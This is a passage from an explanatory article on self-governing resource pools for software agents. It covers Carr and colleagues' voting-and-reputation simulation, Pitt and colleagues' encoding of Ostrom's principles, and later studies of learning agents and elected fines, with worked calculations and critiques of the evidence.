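Agents can manipulate the vote on τ in the way the theorem describes. Suppose five selfish agents propose 0, while four of the ten responsible agents propose 30, four propose 34 and two propose 36. If ties go to the lower value, the run-off is between 0 and 30, and 30 wins. If one of the agents that wanted 36 proposed 34 instead, the run-off would be between 0 and 34, and 34 would win. That agent prefers 34 to 30, so it gains by misstating its preference, but it is a responsible agent and does not harm the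 pool.

The selfish agents, by contrast, tell the truth when they vote for τ = 0, because they want the lowest threshold, so a rule under which no agent could gain by lying would not stop them. Such a rule exists if each agent prefers thresholds closer to its ideal, which is a narrower range of preferences than the theorem assumes. The chair could take the median, the middle value when the proposals are put in order. By exaggerating, an agent could leave the median unchanged or move it further from its ideal, but never closer. With five selfish agents, the median, which is the eighth of the 15 values, would be the third-lowest responsible proposal, and with eight selfish agents it would be 0.

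The theorem doesn't apply directly to the allocation, since any number of agents may win. Once the members have set τ, an agent can improve its own chances in that round only by giving itself more points, not by pushing a rival down the list. A designer could remove this incentive by ignoring where each voter ranks itself, although two agents could still agree to rank each other first.

Better voting rules can therefore close some loopholes, but they can't protect the pool from a selfish majority. The design also has to keep selfish agents in the minority, either by giving them a reason to change or by making them leave.

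### Learning and leaving

Both can result from the fourth phase, in which the chair updates the pool and each agent updates its estimates of what it gains from each of the two kinds of behaviour. Each agent also updates a separate measure of its satisfaction. Carr and colleagues regard learning as non-essential, but added it to show that peer pressure can rehabilitate a selfish agent.

Each agent has two Q-values, one for selfish and one for responsible behaviour, and always chooses the behaviour with the higher value. Its reward is 1 in a round when it receives resources and 0 otherwise. Under ordinary Q-learning, agents sometimes switched rapidly between the two behaviours, because they had incomplete knowledge and joined and left the system. A run of bad luck can easily mislead an agent that updates every round. Even a responsible agent that receives resources two-thirds of the time has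 a 1 in 27 chance of receiving none in any given three consecutive rounds.

Carr and colleagues therefore used a form of delayed Q-learning, a method from Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent stores its rewards for each behaviour in a buffer and changes nothing until the buffer holds m of them. It then calculates:

new Q = average of (reward + γ × best Q-value at the time) + ε

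Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the future, and ε is a small bonus. The agent adopts the new value only if it differs from the old one by more than 2ε. Either way, it empties the buffer and starts again.

Suppose an agent rates selfishness at 0.8 and responsibility at 0.6, with m = 10, ε = 0.02 and, for simplicity, γ = 0, so that future value is ignored. The agent behaves selfishly for ten rounds and wins three times. The new value is 3/10 + 0.02 = 0.32. This differs from 0.8 by 0.48, which is more than the margin of 0.04, so the agent adopts it. Selfishness now has a lower rating than responsibility, so the agent switches.

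| Wins in ten selfish rounds | New value | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.82 | Keeps the old value of 0.8 and stays selfish |
| 6 | 0.62 | Adopts the new value and stays selfish |
| 5 | 0.52 | Adopts the new value and becomes responsible |
| 3 | 0.32 | Adopts the new value and becomes responsible |

After the switch, the others quickly forgive the agent and rank it higher, so its estimate for responsible behaviour can rise. It returns to selfishness only if that estimate drops below 0.32, which requires winning fewer than three rounds in ten. If the agent has a two-thirds chance of winning each round, this happens in about one buffer in 300.

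The delay has a drawback when agents always choose the behaviour with the higher value. Suppose an agent rates selfishness at 0.06 and responsibility at 0.05. Even if it never wins another round, its new value for selfishness is 0.02. The change is exactly 0.04, which doesn't exceed the margin, so the agent keeps the old value and stays selfish indefinitely.

Strehl and colleagues avoid this trap by starting every estimate at the highest possible value and allowing updates only to lower it, so an untried action looks attractive until the agent has tested it. They proved that such an agent will, with high probability, choose clearly worse actions only a limited number of times. In the 2008 version, estimates can start lower and move in either direction, so a forgiven agent can notice that its prospects have improved. But the proof doesn't carry over, partly because it requires an environment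 with fixed rules, and in the pool the other agents are also changing their behaviour.

The agents also learn as if every round presented the same situation, so they can't learn to be responsible only when the pool is in debt. A more capable learner could. It could then be selfish at all other times without losing its reputation, because the other agents disapprove of τ = 0 votes only during a debt.

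An agent that doesn't change may leave. Its satisfaction, σ, lies between 0 and 1 and changes after each round:

if it receives resources: new σ = σ + α × (1 − σ)

if it does not: new σ = σ − β × σ

where α and β, also between 0 and 1, set how quickly satisfaction rises and falls. With both at 0.1, an agent at 0.5 moves up to 0.55 after a win or down to 0.45 after a loss. If it wins two-thirds of the time, its satisfaction settles around 0.67. If losses count twice as heavily as wins, it settles around 0.5. When satisfaction is too low, the agent stops taking part.

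Exclusion therefore limits the time a selfish agent has to learn. Suppose its satisfaction starts at 0.5, it receives nothing, and it leaves once its satisfaction falls below 0.1. With β at 0.1, it leaves after 16 rounds. If its buffer holds ten rewards, it can switch to responsible behaviour after the tenth round, which gives the others six rounds to forgive it. If the buffer holds 20, the agent leaves before it has learned anything.

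## What the fifteen-agent simulation showed

Carr and colleagues tested the design with PreSAGE, a program for simulating societies of agents. Ten agents whose initial Q-values favoured responsible behaviour ran the pool alone for 3,000 rounds. Five agents whose Q-values favoured selfish behaviour then joined them, and the run continued to about round 6,000.

If peer pressure worked, a newcomer would change its behaviour first and become more satisfied later, once the others had begun to rank it higher. A newcomer that failed to learn would end with very low satisfaction.

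### Four conversions and one departure

Four of the five newcomers learned to behave responsibly, and the established members accepted them. The average satisfaction of the original ten stayed stable.

The fifth newcomer, agent 13, remained selfish. It received resources at first, because the others gave it what Carr and colleagues call the benefit of the doubt. As the others gradually recognised it as selfish, it stopped receiving anything, became extremely dissatisfied and left. The slow recognition is consistent with the reputation rule, under which a selfish agent reveals its selfishness only in rounds that start in debt.

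The paper doesn't explain why agent 13 failed to learn. Its early success may have contributed, since every win supported its high estimate for selfishness. Once it began to lose, it may have left before filling its buffer and so before it could lower that estimate.

One graph in the conference slides labels all five newcomers as having turned responsible, but two later graphs show the selfish agent that never learned. The first graph stops at round 5,000 and the later ones at round 6,000, so Carr and colleagues may have combined two runs, in one of which all five newcomers became responsible. The label could also be a mistake.

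Carr and colleagues reported a single small run because they thought averages would hide the interesting details. Each selfish agent can join or leave the responsible population at any time. In a footnote, they report that the system behaved the same way in several runs with 50 agents, but they give no figures.

Average satisfaction would not distinguish converts from leavers, but the paper could have reported how many newcomers converted in each run, how long they took and whether the pool ever went bankrupt. Without these figures, four conversions out of five are weak evidence. Even if the newcomers had learned independently, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true conversion rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

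### Why the pool can survive without learning

The pool can become stable again if a selfish agent either learns to behave responsibly (conversion) or loses the others' support and leaves (exclusion).

Suppose again that each agent contributes 1 unit and requests 2. After four conversions and one departure, the 14 members can fund seven requests per round. If none of the newcomers had learned and all five had left, the remaining ten could have funded five. In both cases a member can expect to have its request funded half the time, so conversion makes the pool larger but leaves the original members no better off.

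This is why Carr and colleagues can call learning a "non-essential addition". It affects what happens to the newcomer more than whether the pool survives. But they report no run without learning, so this conclusion follows from the design rather than a measured comparison.

Exclusion also depends on the selfish agents leaving voluntarily, since nobody expels them. An agent that stays can still vote on τ even if it wins nothing. In an open system where new selfish agents keep arriving, selfish agents must therefore learn or leave fast enough to remain a minority.

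### What the set-up made easy

The ten original agents began with a preference for responsible behaviour and outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The simulation therefore tests whether an established norm can withstand a selfish minority. It doesn't show how such a norm could arise among agents that start out selfish, or what would happen if ten selfish agents joined at once. Carr and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they limit their conclusion to systems with "a strong moral pretext".

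The agents could also be selfish only through their votes. None could withhold its contribution, as the free-rider does in the public goods game, or take resources without winning enough votes.

Detection was equally simple, because the only offence that counted was a public vote for τ = 0 during a debt, which could be identified without error. Carr and colleagues could therefore test whether reputation worked when it was based on accurate information. Their definition of selfishness also includes consistently voting for low thresholds and ranking oneself first, but neither lowers an agent's reputation by itself.

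Punishing offenders placed almost no burden on the responsible agents, so they had no reason to give it up, whereas Axelrod's agents did give it up. They also could not stop and remain responsible, because the program's definition of responsible behaviour included ranking offenders low. The run therefore supports Carr and colleagues' claim that peer pressure works when punishment places almost no burden on those who punish. It does not show how much of a burden the members would tolerate.

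### What the chair still does

The simulation assumes that the agents have already appointed a chair. The chair closes each vote after a set time, counts the votes, circulates the best past τ and works out how much remains in the pool.

A dishonest chair could therefore affect punishment, even though it can't choose whom to punish. It could close the vote before some ballots arrived, or protect agents that voted for τ = 0 by reporting a surplus when the pool was in debt.

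Members could catch most such errors if they knew the contributions and grants. For example, a pool that starts at −5, takes in 15 units and pays out 14 must end at −4. Any member with the same records could also take over from a chair that failed, but the system would need a procedure for replacing the chair, which the experiment leaves out.

Control over the resource is harder to share. Losing votes hurts an agent only if something physically stops it from taking resources without them. In the simulation, the program does this automatically. A real reservoir would need locked or guarded valves, and whoever controlled them could ignore the vote. Pitt and colleagues later ran a simulation in which agents could take more than their allocation.

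### Three agents that the experiment left out

The next three cases are an analysis of the 2008 rules, not simulations by Carr and colleagues. They use the same illustrative pool of 15 agents, in which seven places on each ballot earn points.

#### An agent that votes just above zero

An agent could always propose τ = 1 and rank itself first. This threshold would bankrupt the pool as surely as a threshold of zero, because almost every agent scores far more than 1 point. Yet the agent would never commit the only act that damages its reputation.

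Five such newcomers would do as well as selfish agents that nobody recognises, and so better than the responsible agents. Responsible agents would then win less often, and if their estimates for responsible behaviour fell far enough, the learning rule would lead them to try selfishness.

This agent is hard to catch with the reputation test. The members could disapprove of any proposed threshold below, say, 20, but that would catch innocent agents too. When ten agents are present, a sensible threshold is only about 15, so an agent that correctly expected low attendance would lose its reputation for proposing it.

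Judging agents over many rounds would be safer. Pitt, Schaumeier and D'Agostino (2011), in *Modelling Resource Allocation in Open Embedded Systems*, propose rewarding agents for accurate forecasts, possibly with a better reputation. They use scoring rules, which compare an agent's stated probability of an event with whether the event happens. Under the kind they recommend, an agent gets its highest expected score by stating its true belief.

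A similar method could measure how far each proposed τ lies from the benchmark that the chair later calculates. If the benchmark is 33, an agent that proposed 30 has a squared error of 9, while one that proposed 1 has a squared error of 1,024. One bad forecast is weak evidence about an agent, but a long series would distinguish the two. The score might still not change the second agent's vote, because a low threshold could be worth more to it than a good reputation.

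Carr's later work also moved away from relying on a single act. The simulation in his 2011 doctoral thesis, *Executable specification of adaptive open norm-governed computational systems*, infers agents' private preferences from the strategies they publicly propose and uses them to identify conflicts between the agents' goals.

#### An agent that alternates

Another agent might behave selfishly in every other round, voting for τ = 0 and ranking itself first. If the pool starts in debt in one round out of ten, the others catch this agent about once in 20 rounds.

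With ten agents in good standing, five known offenders and a threshold of 32, an agent in good standing wins about 67% of the time. Ranking itself first raises this to about 82%. The alternating agent therefore wins about 74.5% of the rounds in which the others haven't excluded it. Over 20 rounds, its expected wins depend on how long the others take to forgive an offence:

| Conduct | Rounds of exclusion per offence | Expected wins in 20 rounds |
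|---|---|---|
| Always responsible | – | 13.4 |
| Alternating | 1 | 14.2 |
| Alternating | 2 | 13.4 |
| Alternating | 5 | 11.2 |

An agent that alternates between complying and offending gains if the others forgive it after one round, breaks even if they forgive it after two, and loses if they forgive it after five. The agents update their opinions before they allocate resources, so an offender's first round of exclusion is the round in which it offends.

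This agent makes forgiveness harder to get right. Carr and colleagues want the others to forgive a repentant agent quickly, but they don't specify how quickly. Quick forgiveness helps newcomers that have really changed, but it also means that occasional selfishness carries little penalty. A reputation that can only be good or bad makes the problem worse, because a twentieth offence then counts the same as a first.

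#### A bloc that votes for its own members

Finally, suppose several agents propose sensible thresholds but agree to rank one another at the top of their ballots. Nobody has reason to disapprove of their votes on τ, so all 15 agents have good reputations. Each bloc member ranks itself and its allies in the top places, in random order, and gives the remaining points to outsiders at random. The outsiders rank everyone at random.

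| Agents in the bloc | Expected points, bloc member | Expected points, outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1 | 27.6 |
| 2 | 37.3 | 26.6 |
| 3 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| 5 | 43.7 | 20.2 |

Even two agents gain noticeably by cooperating. In a bloc of five, each member would win a grant nearly every round, leaving about two of the seven grants for the ten outsiders. Each outsider would then contribute 1 unit per round and receive an average of 0.4.

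The pool would remain solvent because the bloc votes for sensible thresholds. But the outsiders would grow dissatisfied and leave, and the bloc depends on their contributions because five agents alone can fund only two requests per round.

This bloc is a problem for the Borda count because agents can exchange points with their allies. Pitt and colleagues' 2011 comparison of voting rules rates the Borda count "low" on robustness and two kinds of run-off "high". The comparison covers single-winner votes, so it applies only loosely to a pool that can grant seven requests.

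Public ballots would help the outsiders more than a different rule might. An honest agent that ranks ten equally reputable agents at random will put any given one of them first or second about one time in five. If two agents rank each other first or second in every round, the others can soon infer an agreement. To act on it, they would have to record patterns of votes between agents, which the 2008 reputation rule doesn't do.

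### Degrees of selfishness, gossip and scale

Carr and colleagues proposed allowing degrees of selfishness by giving each agent a propensity to behave selfishly and a corresponding propensity to punish. Agents could then alternate or make small selfish gains, and the model would need a subtler form of forgiveness. The change would also separate responsible behaviour from the willingness to punish. If punishing left an agent any worse off, it could keep the rules itself and leave punishment to others, which is the problem Axelrod's metanorm addressed.

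The proposed use of gossip would fill the gaps in a returning agent's records. In the opinion model that Pitt and colleagues describe, an agent averages the opinions it hears, giving more weight to sources it has more confidence in. Suppose a returning agent rates an unknown member at 0.5 and gives its own opinion a weight of 0.2. Two other agents, whose opinions each have a weight of 0.4, both rate the member at 0.1. The returning agent's new rating is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.18, so it can treat the member with suspicion before seeing it offend.

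In this model, an agent grows more confident in a source when the source's opinions match the agent's own outlook, whether or not those opinions are accurate. Members of a voting bloc could therefore come to trust one another's praise and discount complaints from outsiders.

Gossip would also become more important in larger populations, because each agent would have more members to keep track of. If every agent keeps a record of every other, 15 agents need 210 records, 50 need 2,450 and 1,000 need 999,000. Carr and colleagues suggested that a large society might use central reputation registers and the equivalent of a police force, at a much higher cost. That would reintroduce central enforcement, which the fifteen agents had managed without.

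## Ostrom's principles for shared resources, written as software

Pitt and colleagues simulated agents that could take more than their allocation, unlike the agents in the 2008 pool. To protect the pool, Pitt and colleagues wrote rules based on the principles in Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which she drew from the self-governing communities she studied.

### What long-lived communities had in common

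One of Ostrom's cases is a federation of nine irrigation associations, or *zanjeras*, in the northern Philippines. The river destroys their dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock every rainy season, in some years three or four times. In 1980, the average working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour and missed about two. Teams build neighbouring sections of the dam, so each can see whether the others are keeping up. The associations compensate their officials with plots at the far end of the canals, which gives the officials a reason to make sure water gets that far.

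The detailed rules differed from place to place, so Ostrom looked for features they shared. She found seven in all her long-lived cases and an eighth in the larger, more complex ones. Pitt and colleagues turned the first six into software.

| Ostrom's principle | Version in the software |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | A gatekeeper admits and excludes members |
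| 2. Local fit: rules on taking and contributing suit local conditions | The allocation method can change with the level of the pool |
| 3. Participation: most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Members vote on the allocation method |
| 4. Monitoring: monitors are users themselves or answer to the users | A member acts as monitor and reports excess taking |
| 5. Graduated sanctions: penalties depend on how serious the offence is | Suspensions lengthen with each offence and end in exclusion |
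| 6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A member can appeal against a sanction |
| 7. Autonomy: outside authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules | No outside authority exists in the model |
| 8. Nesting: large systems consist of layers, with local groups at the base | Left for later work |

Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, and she was "not yet willing to argue" that the principles were necessary. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) later examined 91 studies and coded 77 cases. For every principle, at least twice as many cases supported it as contradicted it. The link with success was statistically significant at the 5% level for every principle except nesting, which reached only the 10% level.

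Cox and colleagues tested each principle separately because many of the cases lacked information on several of them. Their result therefore doesn't show that a community needs all eight. According to ASU News' *Learning how to share* (2016), researchers who coded more than 60 cases found that successful communities tend to have most of the principles but don't need all of them.

Ostrom's communities also had the advantage of stable populations, which open systems lack. People expected their children and grandchildren to farm the same land, so the weight d they gave to future losses was close to 1.

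### Six principles as rules

Pitt and colleagues wrote the rules in the Event Calculus, a logical language for describing how events change facts. For example, an agent's membership begins when the gatekeeper admits it and continues until another event ends it.

The rules distinguish between what an agent can physically do, what it has the power to do, and what it has permission to do. Any agent can physically take from the pool. Only a member that isn't under sanction has the power to request resources, and a request from anyone else has no effect. In one version of the rules, the gatekeeper has the power to exclude any member, but has permission to do so only once that member has reached the sanction level for exclusion. If it excluded a member sooner, the exclusion would take effect, but the gatekeeper would have broken the rules.

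These powers belong to roles, so another agent can take over a role if its holder leaves or performs badly. The head runs votes, allocates resources, imposes sanctions and decides appeals. The monitor reports how much is in the pool and whether anyone has taken too much. Only members can fill these roles, and one member can hold several.

Suppose members receive resources in the order they ask for them. The head opens a ballot on the allocation method, two members vote for equal rations, and the head closes the ballot. The head must then declare equal rations the winner, which changes the method. Members can also vote on how to count such ballots, for instance by plurality, a run-off or the Borda count.

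### From excess taking to exclusion

Suppose the ration is 50 units. A member requests 60, the head allocates 50, and the member takes 60 anyway. If the monitor checks this member, it reports the excess. The member's offence count rises from 0 to 1, the head imposes a first-level sanction, and the member loses the power to request resources.

In the simulation, this suspension lasts five time steps for a first offence, ten for a second and 15 for a third. After a fourth, the member loses its membership permanently. Its offence count doesn't fall when a suspension ends, so the next offence brings a heavier penalty.

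A suspended member can appeal to the head, who accepts if the monitor hasn't reported that member in the previous 30 steps. The head then lifts the suspension and reduces the member's offence count by one. An appeal against a first report therefore always succeeds, whether the member made a mistake or stole deliberately.

After that, the result depends heavily on how many members the monitor checks per step. If it checks 10%, a member that takes too much at every step has only about a 4% chance of going 30 steps without being reported. If it checks 1%, that chance rises to about 74%, and most appeals by habitual offenders would succeed.

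Pitt and colleagues assume that the monitor never makes a false report. Appeals in their model can therefore excuse accidents, but the model doesn't test whether they would protect an innocent member from a careless or dishonest monitor.

### The testbed

The simulation has 120 agents, of which 100 start as members. The pool starts full, at 10,000 units. Each member makes a request in 90% of steps, for 50 units on average, so the members together want about 4,500 units per step. The refill rate changes every 50 steps between low (up to 3,500 units), moderate (up to 4,500) and high (more than 4,500). The members can therefore take all they want when the refill is high, but must take less when it is low.

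Each member votes for a queue when the pool seems plentiful, typically above 7,500 units, and otherwise for equal rations. Half of the outsiders take resources they have no right to. In some experiments, half of the members also take up to 20% more than their allocation, and 5% of members take the wrong amount by accident.

Pitt and colleagues ran each combination of principles 100 times, for up to 500 steps. They measured efficiency as the total amount the agents took from the pool, which could not exceed about 2,002,000 units.

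| Members' behaviour | Principles in force | What happened to the pools | Units taken (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | 1 | All ran out around step 140 | 597 |
| All comply | 1 and 2, few checks on outsiders | All ran out around step 140 | 602 |
| All comply | 1 and 2, frequent checks on outsiders | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
| All comply | 1 to 3 | All lasted to the end | 1,993 |
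| Half take too much, plus accidents | 1 to 3 | Four-fifths ran out before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765 |
| Half take too much, plus accidents | 1 to 4 | Very few ran out | 1,000 |
| Half take too much, plus accidents | 1 to 5 | None ran out | 1,537 |
| Half take too much, plus accidents | 1 to 6 | Very few ran out, all early | 1,581 |

Voting on the allocation method made the biggest difference when all members complied. But the comparison changes both who chooses the method and how often. Members vote at every step, whereas without principle 3 an outside party chooses the method in the same way they would, but only once every 50 steps. An outside party that chose at every step might have done just as well, so the result is clearer evidence for the value of reacting quickly than for the value of participation.

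Monitoring saved most pools by removing members. Without graduated sanctions, a single reported offence meant exclusion, and far more than 50 members were gone by the end, although only 50 were habitual offenders. The accidents can explain the extra exclusions. Suppose accidents strike a random 5% of members at each step, and half of these accidents involve taking too much. If the monitor checks 10% of members, an honest member has a 0.25% chance of being reported at each step, or about a 71% chance over 500 steps.

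Graduated sanctions kept many more members in the institution, because offenders could change their behaviour and honest members could stay after an accidental offence. Appeals kept even more members, but a few pools ran out because some deliberate offenders won their appeals and then had less reason to change.

### What monitoring costs

Checking a member uses 50 units from the pool, and checking an outsider uses 5. Checking 10% of 100 members therefore uses 500 units per step, as much as ten members request. Pitt and colleagues tested different checking rates without accidents, graduated sanctions or appeals. The figures in brackets are thousands of units taken.

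| Members checked per step | All members comply | Half take too much |
|---|---|---|
| None | No pool ran out (1,987) | All ran out before step 160 (606) |
| 1% | Very few ran out (1,829) | Almost 95% ran out before step 175, the rest before step 410 (734) |
| 10% | All ran out before step 150 (405) | 30% ran out before step 175, none later (1,306) |

Monitoring at the rate that saved most pools with dishonest members destroyed every pool whose members were honest. Even when members are dishonest, monitoring uses about as many resources as it could prevent them from stealing. If 50 members each take 10 units too many in 90% of steps, the pool loses 450 units per step on average, while checks use 500. Monitoring still helps these pools because excluded members stop drawing from them altogether.

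A designer could check less often and impose heavier penalties instead. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of the field, describes the reverse, in which frequent monitoring allows milder sanctions. Suppose a member requests 50 units at every step and takes 60. At a 10% checking rate, it gains about 100 extra units before the first report, then loses 250 in a five-step suspension. At a 1% rate, it gains about 1,000, so a suspension would have to last more than 20 steps to deter it.

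However, heavy penalties are risky where accidents are common, as the exclusion of so many honest members showed. The best rate of monitoring also depends on how many members are dishonest, which the others can't know without monitoring. Pitt and colleagues conclude that an institution needs a way to learn about its members and adjust its rules. Changing the rules also takes resources, which their simulation leaves out.

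### Are the principles necessary and sufficient?

Pitt and colleagues conclude that Ostrom's principles are "necessary and sufficient" for lasting electronic institutions, but their results support a narrower claim. When all members complied, the first three principles were enough, and adding frequent monitoring ruined the pool. They accept that principles 4 to 6 become necessary only when members break the rules. Even then, every pool survived without appeals, the sixth principle, though appeals improved membership and efficiency.

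The experiments also added the principles in order. To test whether each one was necessary, Pitt and colleagues would have had to remove them one at a time from the full set. For instance, they didn't try graduated sanctions and appeals without votes on the allocation method.

In the simulation, the six principles kept nearly every pool going for 500 steps, but whether they are sufficient depends on what the agents can do. The simulation's dishonest members take at most 20% too much and can become more compliant after a sanction. They can't bribe the monitor or form a voting bloc. The result therefore doesn't show how the principles would perform against agents that look for weaknesses in the rules.

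The simulation could not test the other two principles. Autonomy holds automatically because there is no outside authority to interfere, and nesting needs more than one institution. Pitt and Diaconescu explain in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources* that nesting is difficult because each community must pursue its own goals and idea of fairness while also serving those of a larger community.

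Enforcement in the testbed is also more centralised than in Ostrom's villages. The full rules let members elect the gatekeeper and vote as a jury on exclusions, but in the experiments the head, gatekeeper and monitor are always in place, and members vote only on how to allocate resources. These three officials can detect and punish offences whatever the other members want, so together they amount to a central enforcer. The members of a zanjera elect their own officers. The experiments therefore show that the rules can work when reliable officials apply them, but not that members could keep those officials reliable.

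Participation doesn't guarantee fair rules either. Pitt and Diaconescu point out that software agents have no concept of fairness unless a designer supplies one. They describe a later experiment by Pitt, Busquets and Macbeth, in which the pool could not meet every request in a single round but could satisfy everyone over time. The program ranked the agents by several kinds of claim, such as need or productivity, and combined the rankings in a weighted Borda count. The agents decided the weight of each claim. Allocations could be very unequal in one round but became very fair over many, and could be fairer than those from queues, rations or random assignment.

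Recent designs for societies of AI agents still use Ostrom's list. *AgentCity* (2026) uses the eight principles to evaluate an economy of agents that share a limited pool of resources and must also produce things together. *Governance by Design* (2026) argues that the eight principles would still leave gaps, because Ostrom could assume that members of a local community had stable, shared values. An internet-wide system would also need ways to certify what agents can do and to establish common values. This objection fits Ostrom's description of her cases, whose members shared a past and had no sharp differences that could divide them.

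### When agents learn whether to comply

Pitt and colleagues designed their institution in advance. In *Social and Asocial Learning in Collective Action Problems*, Lewis and Ekárt (2017) asked whether agents would learn to comply with such an institution, and whether their learning could destroy it.

Researchers at Aston University simulated agents that draw from a pool in a fixed order. An agent that gets everything it wants sometimes asks for slightly more next time, and one that doesn't sometimes asks for slightly less. Without an institution, the agents at the front learned that they could take as much as they liked, until the first agent took everything. But the agents in this run could change only their demands and had no way to propose or adopt rules, so the run doesn't show that learners couldn't create an institution of their own.

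The other runs include an institution that sets rations and checks 10% of the agents in each round. An agent caught taking too much loses what it took and can't request resources for a while. Further offences bring longer bans and eventually permanent removal. In some runs the institution also grants pardons, which lower an agent's sanction level after ten rounds without another detected offence.

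Lewis and Ekárt first gave every agent a fixed 90% chance of complying. Without pardons, the institution eventually removed its members and collapsed, whereas with pardons most agents remained members and the shares stayed highly equal. Such an agent gets caught in about one round in 100, so if its record is permanent, it will eventually reach the limit. With pardons, its sanction level rises further only if it is caught again within ten rounds, which has about a 10% chance.

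They then let the agents change their chance of complying, using three methods of learning.

| How agents learn | Without pardons | With pardons |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent copies the majority | Institution lasts | Institution lasts |
| Dissatisfied agents copy satisfied ones | Institution loses members or collapses, especially if few agents comply at first | Losses are smaller |
| Dissatisfied agents either copy satisfied ones or try a random change | Institution collapses fairly quickly | Institution lasts a very long time, with nearly equal shares |

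Copying the majority worked even when the agents started with only a 10% chance of complying. While the pool was plentiful, many agents had no need to exceed their rations, so they appeared to comply and others copied them. The result depends on the pool being plentiful at the start. A group that began during a shortage might instead copy agents that exceeded their rations.

Copying satisfied agents was less reliable because an agent that gets what it wants by breaking the rules has no reason to learn. Random changes caused a different problem, because agents sometimes break the rules while experimenting, and an institution without pardons permanently holds each violation against them. With pardons, the institution initially lost only about one agent every five million rounds, although Lewis and Ekárt note that it would still fail eventually.

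A more calculating agent could exploit the pardons, as it could quick forgiveness in the 2008 pool. It could take too much until it was caught, comply for ten rounds until its sanction expired, and then start again. The agents in the study can't discover this strategy, because each has a single probability of complying that doesn't depend on its current sanction. In both simulations, the researchers, not the agents, decided how severe the penalties were and when they expired.

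## Letting members vote on the penalties

Agents can also choose the penalties themselves. In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) simulated four agents that share a resource, learn how much to take from it, and hold elections to set the fines for taking too much. Zosh, Pape and Guilfoos (2026) published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, but the model's figures here come from the 2024 manuscript.

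### The harvesting game

In each round, every agent takes between 0 and 5 whole units. Its payoff is:

payoff = own harvest − 0.8 × average harvest − 0.05 × (average harvest)²

Each agent keeps everything it takes, but all four share the harm equally. If everyone takes 2, each receives 2 − 1.6 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is the most they can achieve together. If everyone takes 5, each receives 5 − 4 − 1.25 = −0.25.

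An extra unit costs the agent that takes it less than a third of a unit, so a selfish agent always does best by taking 5. If the other three agents take 2 each, the payoffs are:

| Own harvest | Own payoff | Gain over taking 2 | Payoff of each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 1.49 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 2.42 | 2.22 | −0.58 |

The agents have to learn these payoffs. Each keeps a running average of the payoff from each harvest level, and either picks the level with the highest average or experiments. It always experiments at first, but the chance of experimenting halves about every 1,400 rounds and is down to 8% after 5,000. When it experiments, it is more likely to try levels that have given high payoffs before.

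In most versions, agents also generalise between similar harvests, so a bad result from taking 5 slightly lowers an agent's estimate for taking 4. Without fines, selfish agents of this kind soon learned to take 5.

### Why learners need higher fines

Zosh and colleagues first worked out the best fines for perfectly rational agents that very occasionally take a random amount by mistake. The fines leave the group, so a fine for a mistake is a loss to everyone. The best fines are therefore just large enough to cancel the gain from taking more than 2: 0.75 for taking 3, 1.49 for taking 4 and 2.22 for taking 5.

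They then looked for a schedule of fines that suited learners. A simulated planner, which weighted all four agents' payoffs equally, began with random fines of up to 10. At each step it tried seven variations in simulated games and kept whichever schedule produced the highest total payoff. It ran this search from 25 starting points, for 10,000 steps each time.

To compare schedules, Zosh and colleagues measured how much of the gap between −0.25 and 0.2 the agents recovered:

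share recovered = (average payoff + 0.25) / 0.45

The average includes the fines that agents paid and their losses while they were still learning.

| Schedule | Fine for taking 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.3% |
| Derived for rational agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 2.22 | 15.2% |
| Planner, agents that don't generalise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 2.13 | 2.42 | 91.3% |
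| Planner, agents that generalise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.70 | 10.00 | 91.5% |
| Elections | 0.05 | 2.70 | 0.01 | 2.92 | 1.75 | 5.53 | 81.1% |

The schedule for rational agents failed because it gave learners almost nothing to learn from. When the other three agents take 2, an agent gets the same payoff, 0.2, whether it takes 2, 3, 4 or 5. A learner that compares its past payoffs therefore has no reason to settle on 2, although a rational agent has no reason to depart from it.

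Each experiment also leaves the other agents worse off. An agent that takes 5 and pays the fine of 2.22 ends up with the same 0.2 as before, while the other three lose 0.78 each.

Slightly higher fines solve both problems. Under the planner's schedule for agents that generalise, taking 3 or 4 pays at least 0.2 less than taking 2, a difference that shows up in an agent's averages. Because agents experiment more with harvests that have paid well, the fines also make them try the harmful ones less often. In the theory, rational agents make mistakes at random, so higher fines can't make their mistakes rarer.

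Some loss is unavoidable while agents are learning. Even agents that valued everybody's payoff equally, and so needed no fines, recovered only about 97%.

### Two parties and four voters

Zosh and colleagues then replaced the planner with two competing parties. Each starts with a random schedule of six fines, one for each harvest level. An election has four steps:

1. Each party offers its schedule to the voters.
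2. Every agent simulates a few games under each schedule to forecast its own payoff. For the schedule already in force, it also takes past results into account.
3. Every agent votes for the schedule with the higher forecast. The schedule with more votes takes effect, and chance decides a tie.
4. The winning party keeps its schedule. The losing party goes back to whichever of its recent schedules won more votes, then gives each fine a 50% chance of a random change, usually of less than 1.

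After 20,000 elections, the agents had a penalty schedule under which they learned to take 2. Their average payoff was 0.115, so they recovered 81.1% of the lost welfare (0.365/0.45).

The system works even though the agents vote for their own payoffs and the parties want only to win, because the same schedule of fines applies to everyone. An agent that votes for a fine on taking 5 gives up the chance to take 5 unfined, but the fine also restrains the other three, and each agent does better when all four take 2 than when all four take 5.

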